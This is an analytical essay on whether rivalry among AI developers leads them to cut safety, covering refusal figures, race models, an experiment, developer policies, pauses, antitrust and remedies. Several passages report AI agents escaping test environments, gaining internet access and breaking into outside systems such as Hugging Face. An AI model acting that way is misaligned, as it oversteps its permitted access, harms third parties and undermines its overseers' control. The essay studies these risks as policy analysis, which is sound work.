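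### Why published figures can be too low or too high

Many of these figures come from the organisations that built the safety measures, which have a reason to choose favourable tests. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis found that a weaker model answered in place of Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, and the figure for Agents' Last Exam was 35%. Anthropic's figure may still be correct, since difficult science is more common in tests than in ordinary traffic, but it is a poor guide for a buyer whose work resembles the tests.

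Refusal rates also miss customers who have given up. A security company that expects an agent to refuse its requests will stop sending them or choose another agent. The refusal rate then falls even though the developer has lost business.

Other figures describe early versions, so a buyer who relied on them would overestimate the burden of later ones. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced its first weapons filters, mentions a prototype with high refusal rates and computing costs. The version the company reported that year added 23.7% to computing costs, and its successor adds about 1%. The 85% cut in biology fallbacks came only two months after Fable 5's release.

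Safety measures can start to reduce performance more again as models become more capable, because developers have more to block. Anthropic's earlier biology filters covered a narrow set of questions about weapons. Anthropic extended them to most of biology and chemistry for Fable 5 because it was no longer sure the narrow set was enough. According to Anthropic's support pages, Fable 5.2 still runs safety checks on every request and blocks some without passing them to another model.

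## Does rivalry lead developers to cut safety?

A developer loses customers over a safety measure only if its rivals go without it. Each developer therefore has a reason to watch its rivals, and perhaps to drop safeguards they lack. Researchers have modelled such races since at least 2013. In most of their models, rivalry makes developers less careful, but the models differ on whether extra competitors increase the danger and whether developers behave better when they can see what their rivals are doing.

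### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams trying to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins, where

score = c − s

Each unit of safety therefore sets a team back by the same amount in the race. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and winning with a working system is worth 1. If a rival builds a working system, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

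The value of μ determines how much cutting safety helps a team win. If μ is 10, capabilities usually differ by several points, and a team that drops every precaution gains only one point. If μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable, so the smallest cut in safety wins the race, and all of them end up taking no precautions. In that case a small gap decides the race, just as small gaps are claimed to decide the market.

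Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes the team's own system more dangerous, but that matters only if the team was going to win anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose system fails, so each has less reason to be careful.

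The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a race in which μ is 2, and gives the probability of a disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

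Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous here because teams can see when they would gain by cutting safety. Precautions lower a team's score, so if everyone's capability is public, the leader can take only as many as it can without giving the second team a reason to cut its own safety and overtake. When the two are close, the leader therefore takes very few. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. Extra teams can then make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be weak. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

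In all three cases the most capable team wins, as it would if every team took full precautions, so the teams give up safety without improving their positions.

### Seeing a rival stop

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about information. In their model, two firms keep improving a technology, and each can stop for good at any time. Progress raises a firm's profits but also the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm wants to continue as long as another month of work would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it adds. After that point, it prefers to stop if its rival stops too. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither continues past that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will follow.

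If each firm would be slow to learn that the other had stopped, both may continue until disaster. When trust is so low that each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, every equilibrium of the model ends in disaster. Detecting a stop sooner doesn't always help, because at middling levels of trust it gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information about rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose a safety level once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what their rivals have done and respond. A published benchmark score is information about capability, while an inspector's confirmation that a training run has ended is information about actions. Developers currently publish far more about their capabilities than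 about their actions.

Fudenberg and Koh quote the leaders of two AI developers, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

### More firms, less money for safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed, and the first AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

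When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off with AGI than without it. In UChicago Harris (2026), published by the school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm that had dropped out as hard as one still racing, so the firm may as well stay in and hope to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend part of the extra money on precautions. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors slow down too.

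An earlier model by one of the same economists reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. Polborn (2025) found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that adding more makes the players less reckless. All players in that model settle on the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can last. Economists have therefore not settled whether five leading developers are more dangerous than three, although both models imply that having any rival changes behaviour.

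### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to put numbers on the effect of rivalry. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. A lab's payoff is

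chance that no catastrophe happens × discount for waiting × (prize × chance of winning it + value of the lab)

Going slower usually lowers the risk by giving safety research more time, but it also delays the payoff and makes the lab less likely to win the prize, which represents commercial leadership. In the illustrative calibration, the three labs get through the period in 18 months when they race. They take 69 months when they all use the same research share, set to maximise their joint payoff.

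Two forces push racing labs above the common pace. First, a lab that arrives earlier takes some of the prize from the others, while the labs as a group gain nothing. Second, a catastrophe would destroy all three labs, but each lab deciding how fast to go counts only the third of the added danger that threatens its own payoff.

Gan measures the forces by how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period, before a lab accepts it. Under a common rule, 0.25 percentage points is enough to make up for the wait. A racing lab demands

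Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75 + 7.5 = about 8.3 points

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the strength of the contest and π the prize's share of the total value at stake. The shared hazard triples the 0.25 to 0.75, and the contest adds the other 7.5.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
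| No contest, but each lab counts only a third of the hazard | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest remains, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

How much of the danger comes from rivalry depends on whether rivalry is removed before or after labs start counting the full hazard. Removing rivalry first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the possible improvement. If every lab already counts the full hazard, the chance has fallen to 33%, and removing rivalry provides the remaining 39% of the improvement. Rivalry's average share across the two orders is 65%. Neither order is more correct, because rivalry and ignoring part of the hazard multiply each other's effects. For example, a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger needs only a third as much reward to take a given risk.

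These numbers describe a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability, and set the strength of the contest to produce that split. The model therefore calculates how strong the contest must be if labs race that fast, but provides no evidence that they do. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's average share falls to 44%, so the shared hazard matters slightly more. The common rule nearly stops capability research for years, which no government has proposed. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the risk would fall only to 47%.

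### From races to the sale of agents

All of these models concern how fast developers build dangerous technology. None describes companies choosing between two agents, and Gan leaves customers' payments out of the labs' payoff. A developer in a race also has only one chance to win, whereas a developer that loses a customer can later cut its price or win the customer back with a better agent.

The contest is the part of Gan's model that applies best to the agent market. Gan calculates each lab's chance of winning with the same logit equation as the market-share formula, using arrival dates instead of success rates. In both, only the difference between rivals matters, so a setback that affects everyone equally changes nobody's position. In Gan's calibration, arriving a month early multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 1.08. In the earlier example of a developer that always releases a month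 late, the two agents completed 37% and 30% of their 200-step tasks. At the market sensitivities estimated from OpenRouter's prices, that gap changed the odds of a sale by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8. If those rough estimates are right, a month matters more in today's agent market than in the race Gan describes, though the loss is also much easier to reverse.

Developers share the hazard from an agent only when it harms people other than its buyer, as in the earlier example of an attack on a hospital. If an agent deletes its buyer's database, other developers lose nothing.

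Even if buyers barely respond to small gaps in reliability, a developer may hurry its training and testing to reach the next generation of models sooner.

### Do people who fall behind take more risks?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these ideas on people. They recruited participants online, paired them and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of ending the race, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

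Players who won or tied the race could lose all their earnings from the game if they had chosen Unsafe. For those who chose it in every round, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Choosing Unsafe in half of the rounds halved that chance. Players who lost the race faced no such risk.

The rules strongly rewarded being slightly ahead. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win the whole prize and, even in the 60% version, would expect about 103 points. Because the experiment has a winner-take-all prize built in, it can show how people behave in such a race but not whether the market for agents works this way.

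Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and those who showed a dislike of risk in a separate test behaved much like the others. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants, and the clearest was imitation. If a player was level with the opponent, had just chosen Safe and had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next, seeing the opponent choose Unsafe would raise that chance to about 65%.

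The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind would raise a player's 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This result was barely significant in one of the two full statistical models (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.11). In the estimates for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

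Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these patterns came from exploratory analysis and do not establish cause and effect. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment had no comparison group without one. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI accident can hurt outsiders. The 338 participants, who were recruited online and 44% of whom were South African, may not act like executives with boards, lawyers and safety staff. Still, the imitation result fits what developers have written into their policies.

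### Clauses about what rivals do

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling severe risks. The clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

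Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar exception by late 2024. In February 2026 the company went further and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not first put the required safeguards in place. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

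Both changes are what we would expect if safety is expensive for a developer that acts alone. If safety sells, we would expect the opposite, since a rival without safeguards would be a chance to win cautious customers. But the companies' own explanation doesn't depend on fear of losing sales. Holding back a dangerous system prevents less harm if another is already available. The policies may also have changed because the original promises proved hard to measure or keep. And a clause that permits weaker safeguards doesn't show that a developer has weakened any.

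Former employees have made more direct accusations. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he said safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Another safety researcher who resigned blamed rivals for cutting corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to speed up. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). These accounts are the closest thing to evidence that a leading developer neglected safety while racing. However, only the second researcher names rivalry as the cause, and managers in companies without competitors also ignore warnings.

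### Why did OpenAI pause twice?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026) and moved resources to safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, stopping all training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the resulting changes, including training without any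 live internet connection.

Simple race models do not predict that a developer in a close race will pause on its own. If the two pauses had halted all progress at OpenAI for a combined 25 days, METR's latest doubling time implies that OpenAI's agents would make about 17% more errors per step than an otherwise equal rival's. If the rival's agents completed 37% of 200-step tasks, OpenAI's would complete 31%. The actual loss was probably smaller, because the August pause stopped only part of the training, and staff could prepare the next runs in the meantime. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on Artificial Analysis's general index, so the pauses evidently did not push the company out of the leading group.

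The pauses fit the view that safety failures are bad for business, but explanations that don't depend on customers preferring safer agents are at least as plausible. OpenAI may have feared lawsuits and new laws, or needed time to regain control of its own computers, as any company would after a break-in. The managers may also have thought that continuing was too dangerous.

OpenAI also kept selling. On 29 September, during the second pause, it presented a range of new products, including a personal assistant. Basu reports that on the same day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". A pause in training puts future sales at risk but not current ones, so it is little evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a safeguard that made today's agents less reliable.

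OpenAI says that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. The post proposed requiring all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass agreed capability levels. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had already called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A company would ask for such rules if acting safely alone put it at a disadvantage, but also if it had already paid for safeguards and wanted its rivals to pay too.

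### May rivals agree to slow down?

An agreement between competitors to pause could break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others under the rule of reason. Felstead thinks shared testing or sharing information about incidents would often survive such a review. A coordinated pause is much harder to defend, because it looks like an agreement to limit output, a classic antitrust offence. OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and to help it instead. Even carrying out that promise might count as an agreement to limit output.

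Uncertainty about whether antitrust law allows cooperation can be enough to discourage it. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released, and Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust enforcement may explain this limit. An existing law on joint research protects many collaborations but excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could add a narrow exception for agreements to pause in response to a specific danger. The Justice Department could also review proposed agreements in advance, and work with the Federal Trade Commission to replace the guidelines the two agencies withdrew in December 2024.

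In 2026 Anthropic's Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Altman said that safety work need not wait for one (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (US Chamber of Commerce, *AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

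Anthropic's request is what we would expect from a developer that wants more caution but fears losing ground if it acts alone. The subscribers' explanation is that companies could spend less on research and charge more if they made fewer and slower releases. Both motives could be present, and the same agreement would serve both. A waiver that covered safety tests and pauses but excluded prices, customers and ordinary product releases would reduce the risk of companies cutting research and raising prices, although any long pause affects what customers can buy.

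### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump, OpenAI's president, and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Gan notes that it also includes no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

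The terms fit the idea that developers will accept a burden more readily when their main rivals accept it too, and the idea that safety helps sell products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing that "safety is how trust is earned." But companies facing public anger over break-ins, and a president who opposed new rules, had a simpler reason to sign a voluntary document. Amodei called it only "a start", whereas a White House adviser presented it as the companies taking responsibility, according to Basu. Judging whether it changed the companies' behaviour will require audit results, which they do not have to publish.

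Gan applied the model to the accord and concluded that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much from speed as before. Audits could still reduce the risk by making labs spend more on safety. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs would also put more into capability. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the same increase would reduce the chance to 4%. The model does not cover how well auditors work.

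### What break-ins cost a developer

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four such cases and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own.

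These actions support the view that unsafe conduct hurts developers, but through governments rather than buyers. Neither case has produced a penalty yet. Some lawyers also argue that the European law's research exemption covers tests of unreleased models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Politics may partly explain the timing, since prosecutors and regulators tend to act on well-known scandals.

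The size of a penalty matters too. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A safety measure that reduced a developer's market share from 50% to 45% would cost it a tenth of its revenue. If a fine were the only consequence, breaking the rules would be cheaper than complying, even if the developer was certain to be caught. But the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which could cost far more, and a court could award damages.

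The break-ins happened during tests, and keeping an agent off the open internet while it trains does not make the finished product worse at 200-step tasks. Fear that customers would notice lower performance therefore can't explain the weak barriers. Developers may have been in a hurry, since better barriers take time and staff to build. They may also have made an ordinary mistake, or not foreseen what the agents could do.

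### Which remedies change the incentive?

The main remedies act on different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Common rules | Rivals bear the same cost, so none gains on the others | The temptation to cheat, and competition from developers the rules don't reach |
| Liability | The developer pays for more of the harm it causes | The reward for being ahead |
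| Audits | Buyers, regulators and rivals can see what a developer does | The cost of the safeguards and the reward for speed |
| Cheaper safety measures | The developer loses less performance, time or money | The reward for being ahead, and harm to outsiders that nobody pays for |

Common rules address the rivalry directly and achieve much more than one developer's restraint. When only one of the three labs in Gan's calibration slows to the common pace, the others slow only part of the way, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. It falls to 6% when all three slow to that pace. The rules need to cover every serious competitor, but no Chinese developer signed the White House Accord. They also need inspectors who can detect cheating quickly, because a lab gains the most by secretly speeding up while the others comply.

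Perfect liability would roughly match the case in which each lab counts all the hazard it adds, where the risk falls substantially, to 33%. But no developer could pay for the worst disasters, so liability should work much better for smaller ones, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems.

An audit alone does not reduce the cost of a safeguard or the advantage of a rival that skips it. But it can change behaviour by giving buyers, insurers and courts evidence to act on. It can also help sustain a pause, which competitors will keep to only while they can verify that others are doing the same. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that auditors should report quickly on whether a developer has stopped or kept its safeguards running. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, publishing details of how close each lab is to the next breakthrough could make the race worse.

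Gan also considers full openness, in which every lab immediately publishes its findings about capability. No lab could then get ahead, and in the model they all slow to the common pace. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and their releases would also reach foreign rivals and anyone who wanted to misuse the technology.

Developers don't need an agreement to adopt safety measures that reduce reliability less, because each can benefit from them even if its rivals do nothing. Suppose engineers halved the reliability lost to a safeguard, from 0.1 percentage points per step to 0.05. On 200-step tasks, at the sensitivities estimated from OpenRouter's prices, a developer that started with half the market would keep 43% to 47% of it instead of 36% to 45%. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, halving how far safety sets a team back has the same effect as doubling μ. With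 five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk in the table falls from 60% to 20% if no team knows any team's capability, and from 67% to 45% if every team knows every team's capability.

When safety research becomes more productive, developers may use part of the gain to go faster. In Gan's calibration, a 25% increase in productivity would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if labs kept their pace, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can race or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. It finds that racing can persist even when that rate is close to the technology's maximum rate of progress. Cheaper safeguards therefore help most with measures that slightly weaken an agent in use, where lost sales are the main obstacle. They do much less to change a developer's reasons for rushing its next model.
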